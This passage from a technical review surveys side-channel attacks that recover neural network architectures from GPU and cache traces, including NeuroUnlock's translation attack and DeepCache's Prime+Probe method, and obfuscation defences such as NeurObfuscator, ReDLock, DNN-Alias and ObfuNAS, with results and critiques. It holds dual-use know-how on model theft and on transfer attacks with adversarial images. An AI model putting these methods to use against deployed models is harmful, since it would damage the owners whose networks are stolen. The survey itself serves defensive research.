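To test the disguises for layer sizes, Li and colleagues used the second convolution of VGG-19, which has 64 input and 128 output channels. They trained their attack model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose estimates are averaged), on about 50,000 traces of single convolutions. When they applied no disguise, the model predicted both channel counts correctly.

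Making the layer before the target a quarter wider gave a DER of 1.20 and raised latency to 1.04 times the original. Most of this error also came from the attacker misreading the target's new size. The widening raised the target's input channels from 64 to 80, so an attacker who read the new size exactly would have had a DER of 16/64 = 0.25.

The other two rewrites didn't change the number of channels, so their whole effect came from misreading. Enlarging the previous layer's filters from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 gave a DER of 0.88 at 1.05 times the latency. The added latency was this small only because that layer has just three input channels, for red, green and blue. In most other cases, the team considered enlarging filters too slow to be practical. Two dummy additions on the previous layer gave a DER of 0.42 at 1.04 times the latency. They had no effect on the target layer, because its convolution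 runs as two kernels and the compiler fused the additions only with the second.

Both the attack model and the DER left out filter width because it rarely changes in ordinary networks. But kernel widening changes it, and an attacker who knew this could train a model to estimate the width as well.

Combining all the size disguises, including changes to the compiled code (the most effective kind), gave much higher error rates:

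| Latency budget | DER | Attacker's estimate (input, output channels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 64, 128 |
| 1% | 2.05 | 177, 91 |
| 2% | 2.51 | 207, 93 |
| 5% | 2.80 | 225, 92 |
| 10% | 3.24 | 176, 319 |
| 20% | 3.43 | 141, 413 |

The first percentage point of added latency raises the DER by 2.05 and the second by 0.46. Between 10 and 20 per cent, each point adds only about 0.02. The LERs for layer sequences also rise more slowly as the budget grows. The team explains this slowdown in the sequences by noting that the set of possible rewrites is fixed, and the search first uses those that add the least latency and have the most effect. With a larger budget, it can add only rewrites that achieve less for the same time. Allowing the tool to rewrite its own added layers would give it more options, but the search would take longer and the new options would not necessarily be fast to run.

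An owner therefore gets most of the measured benefit from the first 1 or 2 per cent of overhead, and a larger overhead budget would be a poor defence against a better attack model. If an attacker learned to read the low-overhead rewrites correctly, the owner would have to rely on those with higher overhead.

### The same trace on every run

After the search, the tool compiles one rewritten network, so the machine performs the same operations in the same order for every input. This removes the main weakness of random padding and decoys, which is that an attacker can average out the added randomness over many runs. Averaging runs of the rewritten network only gives the attacker a cleaner trace of the obfuscated architecture.

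However, the obfuscated architecture may be all the attacker needs. Chen and colleagues widened an Inception network and compared the result with a network of the same size trained from scratch. Both reached the same final accuracy, but the widened one reached it sooner. They conclude that a network's true size determines how accurate it can become. Someone who steals a widened architecture without its weights can therefore train all of its channels, including those that were only copies in the victim's version.

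The thief may even get a better network than the owner's. Zhou and colleagues give an example from NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of small image classifiers with known accuracies. When the search aimed for the greatest difference in architecture, a network with 77.2 per cent accuracy was disguised as one that reaches 93.02 per cent after training. The example is extreme, because few owners would protect a network so much less accurate than similar ones. But it shows that a large difference between the two architectures doesn't make the stolen one less valuable.

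An attacker who wants the original design can look for typical signs of rewriting. Two equal convolutions that read the same input and feed a concatenation can always become one larger convolution, and the attacker loses nothing by merging them even if the designer intended two. A 1 × 1 convolution with equal numbers of input and output channels, directly after an activation, might be an identity layer, but real networks also use such convolutions, and removing one that belongs to the original design could make the copy less accurate.

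An attacker can learn these rules from data. NeurObfuscator is open source, so anyone can use it to rewrite random networks and collect as many pairs of original and obfuscated architectures as they like. *NeuroUnlock* trains a model on such pairs to learn which rewrites the search tends to select and how to reverse them.

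## Attacks that learn to undo the rewriting, and the responses

NeurObfuscator uses a genetic search to choose from a short list of rewrites. The search favours those that confuse an attack most while adding the least running time, so the resulting networks follow patterns. In *NeuroUnlock*, Ahmadi and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn these patterns and recover the original architecture. Other defences choose rewrites at random, make the layers look alike, or accept that the attacker will read the disguised architecture and try to make it useless to them.

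### Translating a network back

The team treated the problem as translation, as if the rewritten network and the original were the same text in two languages. Their attacker has system privileges on the machine with the victim's GPU, can query the network, and has a public set of suitable training images. The attacker also has a copy of the obfuscation tool but knows nothing about the victim's architecture. Access to the tool is a modest assumption because NeurObfuscator's source code is public, but system privileges are a much stronger one, since the Flush+Reload attacks needed only an ordinary user account.

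To prepare the attack, the team generated 5,000 random image classifiers sized for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-pixel-wide images in ten classes. Each network had 4 to 12 convolutions and 1 to 4 fully connected layers. The team ran them on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, recorded the running time, memory traffic and cache use of every operation, and trained five sequence models to identify layers from these traces. They then generated 2,000 more random networks, rewrote them, and trained a translation model on 80 per cent of the resulting pairs.

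For this model they used OpenNMT, an open-source toolkit for translating human languages. Each layer becomes a word with six parts: the kind of operation, the input channels, the output channels, the filter width, the stride and the padding. For example, a 3 × 3 convolution from 3 channels to 64 becomes "conv2d 3 64 3 1 1". An encoder turns the rewritten sequence into lists of numbers, and a decoder produces the original sequence from them piece by piece. At each step, an attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the next piece.

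During an attack, the translator receives the layer sequence that the trace readers recovered, including their mistakes. According to the paper's description of the method, the training pairs contained such recovered sequences too. The translator could then learn to correct regular reading errors as well as to reverse the rewrites. This would be a considerable advantage, because misreading seems to cause much of the error on disguised networks. (The description of the experiments mentions sequences taken from the networks' code instead, which would contain no reading errors.)

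The team assumed that the attacker recovers every layer's size correctly, so the experiment tests how well NeurObfuscator disguises the layer sequence but not how well it disguises layer sizes.

### How much of the original comes back

On 200 random networks unseen by the translator, translation reduced the average LER from 0.62 to 0.20, or from about six mistakes per ten layers to two. On four standard networks (VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32), it fell from 0.64 to 0.31. The LER between the translator's output and the disguised sequences was about 0.7, so the output was much closer to the original networks than to the disguised ones.

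The attack may have done worse on the standard networks because the translator had learned only from random ones, most of which were shallower than ResNet-20 or ResNet-32. An LER of 0.31 would mean about ten mistakes in a 32-layer network, so the attack narrows the search for the original network but doesn't identify it. An attacker could probably improve on this by discarding sequences in which one layer's output doesn't fit the next layer's input, as the earlier cache attacks did.

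The team trained the recovered version of VGG-11 for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, using the victim's outputs as labels. Its accuracy ended 1.4 per cent below that of the original architecture, which reached about 70 per cent. Careful training usually gets VGG-11 to around 90 per cent on these pictures, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a thief with more time could achieve.

### Fooling the victim with the recovered network

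Ahmadi and colleagues also used substitute models to craft altered images that might fool the victim, a VGG-11. They report these success rates:

| Architecture of the substitute | Altered images that fooled the victim |
|---|---|
| The original VGG-11 | 98% |
| ResNet-34, a public network | 88% |
| Recovered from NeurObfuscator's disguise | 75% |
| Inception-V3, a public network | 48% |
| Recovered from ReDLock's disguise | 40% |
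| GoogLeNet, a public network | 14% |
| Disguised by NeurObfuscator or ReDLock | 0.3% |

Translation raised the success rate against NeurObfuscator from 0.3 to 75 per cent. The paper also reports an average improvement of 51.7 per cent and does not explain how the two figures are related. However, an attacker who ignored the side channel and downloaded ResNet-34 would have succeeded in 88 per cent of cases. For this victim, stealing the architecture was worthwhile only if the attacker recovered it almost perfectly.

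The 0.3 per cent figure also overstates the protection, because the network disguised by NeurObfuscator never learned its task. Its accuracy stayed at about 10 per cent, the same as random guessing among ten classes, so there is no particular reason to expect that images crafted to fool it would also fool a working network. An attacker would notice the failed training long before using the substitute and could switch to a public network.

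### Why 37 per cent and not 2

*NeuroUnlock* also independently measures how much NeurObfuscator slows networks down. The disguised versions of the four standard networks took 1.37 times as long as the originals on average, whereas Li and colleagues had reported an overhead of 2 per cent.

The two figures measure different things. The 2 per cent was a budget that Li and colleagues set for ResNet-18 on an RTX 3090 with ImageNet pictures, which have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 pictures. *NeuroUnlock* does not state the budget behind its 37 per cent. In a later paper, members of the same team ran NeurObfuscator with budgets of 20 and 60 per cent, so the simplest explanation is that they also used a budget well above 2 per cent here.

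Other differences could have added to the overhead. With small images, each convolution finishes quickly, so the fixed time needed to start an extra kernel is a larger share of the total. The search can also exceed the budget, which it treats only as a target. *NeuroUnlock* describes only branching, skipping and deepening. If the team ran the tool without selective fusion, it lacked one of the two rewrites that gave the most protection for the time they took.

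The comparison still counts against NeurObfuscator, because the slower networks were also less well disguised, with an LER of 0.64 instead of 2.44. Part of this gap comes from the choice of networks, since Li and colleagues had found lower LERs for ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 than for the two VGG networks. An owner can therefore request a 2 per cent overhead but can't assume that it will provide the protection reported for ResNet-18.

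### ReDLock: choosing rewrites at random

In the same paper, Ahmadi and colleagues proposed a defence called ReDLock, which gives each layer a separate 50% chance of receiving each of three rewrites: branching, skipping and deepening. On average, one layer in eight stays unchanged, one in eight receives all three rewrites, and the rest receive one or two. ReDLock produces 20 versions of the network this way, runs the trace-reading attack on each, and keeps the version with the highest LER.

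With ReDLock, the average LER before translation was 0.74 on both the random and the standard networks, somewhat higher than with NeurObfuscator. Translation lowered it only to 0.60 on the random networks and 0.64 on the standard ones. The translator removed about two thirds of the error that NeurObfuscator caused on random networks, but less than a fifth of the error that ReDLock caused.

The rewritten networks took about twice as long to run, which fits Li and colleagues' timings of branching, deepening and skipping on single layers. If each rewrite has an even chance of being used, the expected increase is 65 to 134 per cent, half the sum of the three overheads. The team calls this slowdown acceptable and only slightly higher than NeurObfuscator's, although the extra time is nearly three times as great.

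Random selection also leaves the rewrites recognisable. A split convolution is as easy to merge when it was chosen at random as when a search chose it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess which disguise the defender drew from the 8¹¹ (about 8.6 billion) possible for an 11-layer network with eight equally likely treatments per layer. Randomness helps mainly where the trace is ambiguous, as with a possible identity layer, because the translator can no longer resolve such cases by learning what the search usually does. The paper does not test an attacker who uses fixed rules to look for the rewrites directly.

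### DNN-Alias: making the layers look alike

DNN-Alias, a later defence by Ahmadi and colleagues, addresses what makes layers identifiable from a trace. Convolutions, pooling layers and fully connected layers each have a typical combination of running time and memory traffic. If these combinations overlapped enough, no analysis of the trace could tell the layers apart.

The tool measures how different the layers look by the standard deviation of each kind of reading across the kernels in a trace:

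s = √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1) ],

where N is the number of kernels, xᵢ is the reading for kernel i, and x̄ is the average. It adds up the standard deviations for running time, memory reads and memory writes and searches for rewrites that make the sum small. On ResNet-20, for example, the spread of the running times fell from about 80,300 to 54,400, or by 32 per cent. This approach has a practical advantage over NeurObfuscator, because the owner doesn't have to train an attack model for each type of GPU. The search still has to run and time every candidate on the device.

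Layers can be easy to distinguish even when the spread is small. Suppose a network has two large layers that take 100 units of time each and two small ones that take 20. The standard deviation is about 46. If the defender splits each large layer into two halves of 50 units, it falls to about 15, but an attacker can still tell every 50 from every 20. The measure falls partly because the numbers are smaller overall. It also adds quantities with different units, so the reading with the largest numbers dominates the sum unless the tool rescales them first, which the paper does not mention.

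The genetic search works like NeurObfuscator's but uses a different score. With T\* as the original running time, T as the new one and B as the latency budget, the tool tries to minimise

fitness = (sum of the standard deviations) × [(T − (1 + B) · T\*) / T\*]².

The formula as printed is flawed because a candidate that uses exactly the whole budget scores zero, the best possible value, no matter how different its layers look. For example, if the original running time is 100 milliseconds and the budget is 20 per cent, a candidate with a spread of 50 that runs for 119 milliseconds scores 0.005, while one with a spread of 20 that runs for 110 milliseconds scores 0.2. The search would choose the first candidate, even though it is slower and has more varied layers.

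The measured results were still better than those of the earlier tools. On 700 random networks with a 20 per cent budget, the LER ranged from 0.3 to 3.5. On the four standard networks, the trace readers had an average LER of 0.05 without a defence, 1.7 with a 20 per cent budget, and 1.96 with a 60 per cent budget. The last two rates were about 2.5 times those of NeurObfuscator with the same budgets.

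| Defence | LER before translation | LER after translation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.64 | 0.31 | 1.37 times |
| ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.64 | 2 times |
| DNN-Alias | 1.8 | 0.9 or 1.1 | about 1.4 times |

DNN-Alias reports its LER after NeuroUnlock as 1.1 in the introduction and as an average of 0.9 for the standard networks in the results. Either figure is about as bad for the attacker as an empty list of layers. The running time is also uncertain. The paper puts it at about 1.4 times the original, but its detailed measurements show 25 per cent less time for computation, 13 per cent more for memory reads and 40 per cent more for memory writes. It does not explain how these combine.

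DNN-Alias's main weakness is that the network it runs hardly differs from the original. The average LER of 0.1 between the two corresponds to one changed layer in VGG-11 and about three in ResNet-32. An attacker who read the trace correctly would come far closer to the original than NeuroUnlock did, without a translator.

### Attackers who retrain on the new defence

A fair test of these responses would give the attacker a copy of the new tool, as *NeuroUnlock* did with NeurObfuscator. The attacker could then use it to collect traces and pairs of networks, and retrain both the trace readers and the translator.

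It is unclear whether the translator was trained on ReDLock's rewrites. Ahmadi and colleagues introduce its 2,000 networks as examples of NeurObfuscator's work, but later mention both tools in connection with them. They kept a fifth of the set for testing, which would be 400 networks, and tested 200 with each defence. These numbers would fit a set divided equally between the two tools, with 800 training pairs from each, but the paper does not confirm this or say whether each defence had its own translator. If the translator had seen only NeurObfuscator's rewrites, its poor results on ReDLock would show that the two tools differ, not that random rewrites are hard to reverse.

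The evidence for DNN-Alias is weaker. Its threat model gives the attacker the same resources as *NeuroUnlock* does, except for the obfuscation tool. The paper describes 5,000 random networks for training the trace readers and 700 for testing the defence, but no pairs for training a translator on DNN-Alias. The trace readers were apparently trained only on undisguised networks.

This omission matters because DNN-Alias depends on attack models misidentifying layers. An attacker with the tool could disguise a few thousand random networks, label their traces with the layers that actually ran, and train new attack models on them. If the traces of different layers overlapped, the new models would fail too. But a 32 per cent reduction in the spread of ResNet-20's running times leaves large differences, and a model that also uses context, as DeepSniffer does, might learn to exploit them. Neither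 of these papers reports such a test, so the LER of about 1 supports only the claim that existing attack models fail.

### ObfuNAS: a disguise that trains badly

Zhou and colleagues designed ObfuNAS to resist a stronger attacker, who recovers the obfuscated architecture exactly, though not its weights, and can train it as well as the owner could on similar data. The defender can't rely on extraction errors against this attacker, so the obfuscated architecture must be less accurate than the original after training. They illustrate the problem with a network of 77.2 per cent accuracy whose obfuscated version reached 93.02 per cent after training.

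ObfuNAS therefore looks for the rewritten architecture with the lowest accuracy after training, while keeping the number of arithmetic operations below a limit. It uses an evolutionary search whose fitness score is the negative of the accuracy. Training every candidate would take too long, so ObfuNAS uses three collections of architectures whose accuracies can be obtained quickly.

Some of the rewrites are meant to make training harder. Suppose two convolutions with weights W₁ and W₂ read the same input x, and the network adds their results:

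y = W₁x + W₂x.

The defender adds a false shortcut from the output of the first convolution to the input of the second. An attacker who copies this connection gets

y = W₁x + W₂(W₁x + x).

The effect of changing one set of weights now depends on the other, which makes the two harder to adjust together. The owner's version avoids this problem by multiplying the data on the shortcut by zero, but a careful attacker might notice that multiplication because an ordinary shortcut doesn't need one.

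The results varied a great deal between the three collections:

| Collection | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the disguise after training | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, first victim | 84.61% | 82.65% | none |
| NAS-Bench-101, second victim | 89.63% | 87.02% | 14% |
| NAS-Bench-101, third victim | 93.67% | 92.94% | none |
| NAS-Bench-301, four victims | 92.86–94.69% | 91.74–93.68% | 20–50% |
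| AlphaNet, eight victims | 77.78–80.82% | 77.41–80.85% | 12–39% |

At best, the defence reduced the attacker's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and required 0.14 times extra computation. On the AlphaNet networks, which classify ImageNet pictures, the disguised versions were about as accurate as the originals, and three of the eight were slightly more accurate. Zhou and colleagues suspect that shortcuts in these networks make even enlarged versions easy to train. Many modern networks have such shortcuts, so the AlphaNet results may be a better guide than the best case to how the defence would perform in practice.

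The team argues that even one percentage point matters in architecture search, where designers compete over small gains. A thief who wants a working product may accept 87 per cent. The loss may matter even less to an attacker who wants a substitute model to craft deceptive images, but the paper does not test this. The thief could also start from the stolen architecture and try removing connections until it trains better.

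Zhou and colleagues report that NeurObfuscator did worse by this standard, with disguises up to 2.5 points more accurate than the originals. This comparison is not entirely fair to NeurObfuscator, because the team left out its two compiler-level changes and set no limit on running time. Without that limit, the disguise with the greatest gain in accuracy needed more than five times the original's computation, too much for an owner with a budget of 2 per cent.

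### Do disguised networks train?

*NeuroUnlock* and *ObfuNAS* seem to contradict each other. *NeuroUnlock* reports that VGG-11, once disguised by NeurObfuscator, did no better than random guessing during 30 epochs of training. If this were typical, the disguise would protect the owner even from an attacker who recovered the disguised architecture perfectly, and the problem that *ObfuNAS* addresses would not exist.

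The later paper on DNN-Alias suggests an explanation. Ahmadi and colleagues trained two versions of the disguised VGG-11. The architecture that actually ran on the GPU trained as well as the original. The one that the trace readers recovered, mistakes included, did not learn at all and ended with a 75 per cent drop in performance. After NeuroUnlock corrected some of the mistakes, the drop was 10 per cent, and training took about eight epochs longer.

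The failed network in *NeuroUnlock* may have been a misread version too, although the paper calls it only the obfuscated network. Wrongly identified layers can easily produce a design that makes no sense. This could also explain the transfer attack on DNN-Alias, where attacks using the disguised architecture succeeded in only 0.2 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for GoogLeNet. It would be strange for a network that trains normally and differs from the original by about one layer to do so much worse than GoogLeNet.

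The training procedure is another possible cause. Ahmadi and colleagues trained every network for 30 epochs with the same learning rate, and VGG-11 has no shortcuts to help a deepened version learn. Other settings might have worked better for it. The evidence in *ObfuNAS* is limited to fairly regular designs, because Zhou and colleagues considered only disguises whose accuracies they could get from a public table, a predictive model or parts of one large trained network. NeurObfuscator can produce less regular designs.

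An attacker who reads the trace correctly can probably train the architecture they recover. The training failures come from two experiments on a single small network, and in the one where the cause is clear, training failed because the trace was misread. An attacker whose training fails also learns that something is wrong.

### Transformers

All these experiments used convolutional image classifiers. Ahmadi and colleagues left transformers, the networks behind current language models, to future work, and there appear to be no published tests of NeuroUnlock or its successors on them. A transformer consists of many nearly identical blocks, so a few numbers describe most of its architecture. This could make rewriting easier to detect, because a block with an extra layer would stand out from its neighbours. The defender could change every block in the same way, but that would add overhead to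 the whole network.

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that reads a GPU's power consumption and temperature seven times a second, using a tool that ordinary users can run. The attack identified a transformer's family with an average accuracy of over 89 per cent, and its numbers of layers and attention heads (units that work in parallel within a block) with 100 per cent. Splitting a layer in two might do little against such an attack, since each reading combines all the operations that run within a seventh of a second.

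Two papers from 2026 apply obfuscation to transformers under other threat models. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the owner gives each phone a differently rewritten copy of a network, so that deceptive images crafted on one phone are less likely to work on another. The tool splits, inserts and merges layers and slightly alters the weights. In tests that included vision transformers, it reduced the success of such attacks by 49 per cent on average. The attacker unpacks the app and sees the network directly, without a side channel. The paper also warns that an attacker who compares copies from several devices may be able to reconstruct what they have in common, which is a risk for anyone who plans to issue new random rewrites of a network.

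Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, studied defences that hide a transformer's weights from the device's owner by permuting, scaling or masking them. They showed that several published schemes combine the same four basic operations, then built one attack that exploits what these operations leave unchanged. On BERT, ViT and two Qwen2.5 models, the attack produced close copies of networks protected by the older schemes. Their own improved scheme resisted the attack, but they state that they did not adapt the attack to it. Their work concerns weights and excludes hardware side channels, but as with ReDLock and DNN-Alias, it remains open whether the defence would resist an attack adapted to it.

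How companies run large language models may also change what an attacker can see. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding the order of layers in GPU memory, notes that production systems commonly use CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of kernels once and replays it as a unit. According to the paper, replaying leaves no run-time record of the order in which the program launches layers. This would make attacks that watch individual launches harder, whether or not the model is disguised. But the kernels still run one after another, and their memory traffic and power consumption could reveal the architecture.

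## Changing the compiled code

A defender can also change the machine code that runs a network's layers without changing the layers themselves. Deep learning compilers such as TVM can turn the same operation into many different programs, each with its own timing and cache trace. However, the compiler normally searches for the fastest program, and an attacker can run the same compiler to learn that program's trace.

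### One convolution, many programs

For each operation, a compiler chooses a schedule, meaning the loop order, the tiling and the division of work between parallel units. Tiling splits a large computation into blocks small enough for their data to fit in the cache.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCache*, give the example of a convolution with 128 input channels, 256 output channels, 3 × 3 filters and an output of 14 × 14 positions. The simplest program has six nested loops and performs

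256 · 14 · 14 · 128 · 3 · 3 ≈ 57.8 million multiplications.

The untiled version reads so much other data between two uses of the same number that the cache has often discarded that number before the second use. The tiled version splits the output channels into 8 groups of 32, the input channels into 16 groups of 8, and each of the 14 output rows into two halves of 7 positions. It finishes one block of 32 output channels and 7 positions before it starts the next, so there are 8 · 14 · 2 = 224 blocks. It does the same number of multiplications but reuses each piece of data while that data is still in the cache.

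If each block size has to divide its dimension evenly, the compiler could have chosen from 9 sizes for the 256 output channels, 8 for the 128 input channels and 4 for a row of 14, which makes 288 tilings without changing the loop order. With groups of 64 output channels, the same layer would have 112 blocks, each about twice as long. An attacker watching the cache would see a different pattern, repeated half as often. On a GPU, tiling also affects memory traffic and cache use, which attackers' models use to estimate layer sizes.

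### Forced tiling factors in NeurObfuscator

TVM's tuner, AutoTVM, tries schedules on the device and uses a statistical model to choose which to try next. Li and colleagues first tested whether this search was random enough to disguise a layer. They tuned one convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials and got the same schedule each time, because the tuner is designed to find the fastest one. They concluded that standard TVM would not work as a defence, although others had suggested it.

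NeurObfuscator therefore edits the schedule after tuning, which is much quicker than repeating the search with different options. In the paper's example, the tuner split one dimension into factors of 4, 8 and 4, and another into 2, 4 and 2. The tool sets one factor in each group to 1 and makes the other two as nearly equal as possible without changing the product. Setting the first factor to 1 gives 1, 8 and 16 for the first dimension (the product is still 128) and 1, 4 and 4 for the second (still 16).

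This schedule noticeably changed the running time and the use of the GPU's innermost cache, with little loss of speed. Another forced schedule greatly increased running time and memory reads. The paper does not list the slow schedule's factors. In TVM's usual GPU template, one factor sets how many threads run in parallel, so forcing it to 1 could leave much of the GPU idle.

A defender therefore has to measure each altered schedule before using it. The team made 100 random choices across 13 adjustable parameters for its VGG-19 test layer. A few of the schedules raised the dimension error rate (DER) above 1.0 while adding only about 1 per cent latency. The other methods of disguising the layer's dimensions added 4 or 5 per cent latency to reach DERs between 0.42 and 1.20.

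The paper does not mention any forced schedules among the attack model's training examples, so retraining on the tool's output might reduce these errors. Tiling also leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged, so an attacker can check an estimate against the running time. At a 2 per cent budget, the model estimated 207 input and 93 output channels. A layer of that size would need about 2.35 times as many multiplications as the real one, but the running time had barely changed. Running time is only a rough guide on a GPU, but a discrepancy this large might make an attacker suspicious.

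### Automatic tuning as a defence

In *Compilation as a Defense*, Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary tuning, with no forced choices, protects a network. They compiled four networks with TVM and let AutoTVM tune them for up to 500 trials on an Nvidia A100. They recorded each network's activity with Nvidia's profiler and gave the records to DeepSniffer, the GPU attack described earlier. They scored the recovered architectures by fidelity, which ranges from 0 for nothing in common with the real architecture to 1 for an exact match.

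| Network | Fidelity before tuning | Fidelity after 500 trials | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YoloV4 | 0.2220 | 0.1259 | −43.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.1678 | 0.1013 | −39.6% |

The attack already performed poorly before tuning. TVM had also compiled the untuned networks, so the experiment measures only the effect of the search for better schedules, not that of compilation as a whole. DeepSniffer also failed on RoBERTa, a language model, which the team attributes to operations unfamiliar to the attack. Unfamiliar code may also explain the results on the other networks. The paper doesn't mention retraining DeepSniffer on compiled code, and an attack model that wasn't trained on TVM's kernels may misidentify them, tuned or not.

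Trawicki and colleagues write that tuning makes inference faster, which would make it a rare defence with no latency overhead, but they report no running times. Tuning took 83 GPU-hours in total across all the networks and trial counts. The owner has to tune only once per network and device, and may want to do it for the speed alone.

They also suggest tuning a network again whenever the owner detects an attack, so that the target keeps changing. The experiment by Li and colleagues casts doubt on this, because the tuner chose the same schedule three times. The two results are compatible, because tuning changes the trace while it is still finding faster schedules but may change nothing once it has found the best one. To keep the trace changing after that, the owner would have to accept slower schedules.

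If tuning is predictable, an attacker can learn its results. *NeurObfuscator* provides some evidence for this. Its attack models learned from networks compiled with TVM and, with access to all the profiler readings, made almost no mistakes on undisguised networks. However, the paper doesn't say whether the team had tuned each of the thousands of training networks. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* reports that earlier attacks fail on networks whose operations TVM has fused, and describes an attack that learns the patterns of fusion from GPU traces of such networks.

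A compiler could instead take security into account when it chooses a schedule. Han and colleagues (2026), in *CVS*, study small devices on which several processing units share memory. They found that compilation strategies can change an operation's memory traffic enough that attacks succeed on some versions and fail on others. They developed a score that predicts attack success from traces of, for example, memory bandwidth, and it correlated at −0.94 with the attacks' error rates. Using the score to guide TVM and Nvidia's TensorRT compiler raised the attack error rate by 24 per cent over the default settings and latency by less than 5 per cent. The work is still in progress, and a harder test would be to use an attacker who trains on networks compiled with the same score.

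### What a standalone executable removes

On a CPU, compilation also changes what an attacker can monitor. Flush+Reload depends on the framework's shared library. Compilers such as TVM and Glow, which Liu and colleagues also studied, instead generate the code for each layer and put it into one standalone program. The attacker has no copy of that code in shared memory, so Flush+Reload no longer works.

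Prime+Probe needs no shared memory, but the version in *Cache Telepathy* requires the attacker to study the matrix multiplication library beforehand. A compiled network contains its own loops instead, and these differ from one network to the next. Liu and colleagues also rule out GANRED, an earlier attack that builds a copy of the network step by step and compares its cache trace with the victim's. GANRED works only if similar layers leave similar traces, and a compiler may produce very different code for the same layer in two networks.

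Compilation defeats several published attacks and usually makes the network faster. But the compiler chooses a layer's loops based on the layer's type and size and the surrounding architecture, not its weights. It makes the same choices whenever it compiles the same network for the same hardware, so an attacker who can recognise the loops can identify the layer.

### How DeepCache recognises layers

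DeepCache uses Prime+Probe to record which parts of the cache the victim uses over time. The record is a grid with one row per measurement and one column per cache set, and each cell shows whether the attacker's data was still in the cache. Similar patterns repeat as the program works through its blocks. The attack describes each layer by its pattern and the number of times the pattern repeats.

Finding the pattern is difficult because one round of Prime+Probe can take thousands of processor cycles and the record is very noisy. Liu and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to reduce a piece of the record to a short list of numbers. The network learned to ignore the noise because it was trained to produce similar lists for two recordings of the same layer and different lists for recordings of different layers.

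To count the repetitions, they trained a second network to compress the record and then reconstruct it. The network reconstructs most rows well because they resemble the rows before them. It makes larger errors where one repetition ends and the next begins, because the pattern breaks off there, and these errors mark the boundaries.

Finally, the attacker looks up the pattern and count in a database of known layers and chooses the closest match. Each entry lists the layer's type, its settings (such as filter width and number of channels) and the arrangement of its weights in memory. The arrangement could help an attacker who has obtained the raw weights by another attack to put them in order.

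The database came from 30 image classifiers with 372 operations in total. The team left ResNet18 and VGG16 out of the database and used them as victims, running on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-9700K processor. They attacked the innermost cache (L1), which requires the attacker to run on the same core as the victim, and the last-level cache, which can be attacked from any core on the same chip.

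| Compiler and victim | L1: layer types | L1: settings | Last level: layer types | Last level: settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM, ResNet18 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| TVM, VGG16 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ResNet18 | 94.4% | 71.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, VGG16 | 81.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

DeepCache doesn't recover the connections between layers, but checking which layer sizes fit together, as in earlier cache attacks, reduced the possible connection graphs from more than ten million to 16 for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18. The same check let the team manually correct 8 of 11 errors made with the L1 cache.

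The results show that compilation alone does not hide a well-known architecture, but they cover only two networks with about 20 operations each. Both victims also use common layer sizes. If the database contained similar networks such as VGG19, it would have held most of the victims' layers. For a custom design with unusual sizes, the attacker would have to compile many more layers and record their traces, which is laborious but possible because the compilers are public.

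### Less optimised code and the L1 cache

The results in the table are weakest for Glow with the L1 cache, because some loops fill the cache too quickly for the attack to follow. Liu and colleagues examined one such loop, which ran 512 times and read two new cache lines each time. The L1 cache holds 512 lines, so the loop filled it after 256 iterations and then filled it again. This took less time than one round of Prime+Probe, so the attacker saw only that the program had used every cache set. Such featureless traces caused 9 of the 12 errors that the team examined.

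This accidental protection came from code that used the cache poorly, and Liu and colleagues expect it to disappear as Glow's developers improve their compiler. It also failed against attacks on the last-level cache, which is too large for such a loop to fill. Through that cache, DeepCache identified every operation that Glow had compiled.

The team proposes producing the same effect deliberately by adding code to each computation-heavy part of the program. This code would access the cache sets that the original code does not use, so that every measurement would show all sets in use. They expect this to require few extra cache accesses, but they did not build it. The Glow results suggest that the added code would also have to cover the last-level cache, which could require many more accesses.

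They did test another countermeasure, PathORAM, in simulation. It arranges the data in a tree, and whenever the program needs one item, it reads everything on a randomly chosen path that contains the item, so an observer cannot tell which item the program needed. This protected the compiled networks but required at least six times more cache accesses. They did not measure the running time.

Neither countermeasure changes the schedule. DeepCache assumes the victim uses the compiler's default optimisation, so forced tiling factors like NeurObfuscator's could make its database useless. Liu and colleagues did not test this. An attacker could respond by adding alternative schedules to the database. With 288 tilings for each of 372 operations, it would have about 107,000 entries, and the defender could make the search even harder by changing the loop order. However, the attacker could narrow the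 search using the total running time, since a reasonably fast schedule can't take much longer than the default one.

### Hiding the program from static analysis

Compilation creates a separate risk if the attacker can obtain the program file, for example from a phone. Several tools can reconstruct a network from such a file by recognising the typical loops of each kind of layer. *FlatD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, describes a defence against these tools built into TVM's code generation. The defence breaks each function into small pieces and adds code that decides at run time which piece to execute next. It also encodes the table of destinations, so that an analyst who only reads the file struggles to reconstruct the loops.

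FlatD hides the program's structure from someone who has the file but is not running it. DeepCache's attacker has no access to the file but can watch the cache while the program runs. The disguised program still multiplies the same numbers, and its jumps do not change the order in which it reads them from memory. DeepCache's L1 attack monitors the cache that holds these numbers, so FlatD would probably do little against it.

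### Changing the matrix multiplication library

An owner who keeps using an ordinary framework could change the matrix multiplication library instead. Cache Telepathy estimates layer sizes by counting the blocks into which the library divides its matrices. Yan and colleagues ruled out removing the blocks, because the multiplication would then use the cache very inefficiently. In their 2018 preprint, they suggested removing only an optimisation in the first round of one loop. The attacker would then need a much more detailed timing analysis to recover two of the three matrix dimensions exactly. They expected a tolerable slowdown but did not measure it. In 2020, however, they wrote that the change would make some dimensions only slightly harder to recover.

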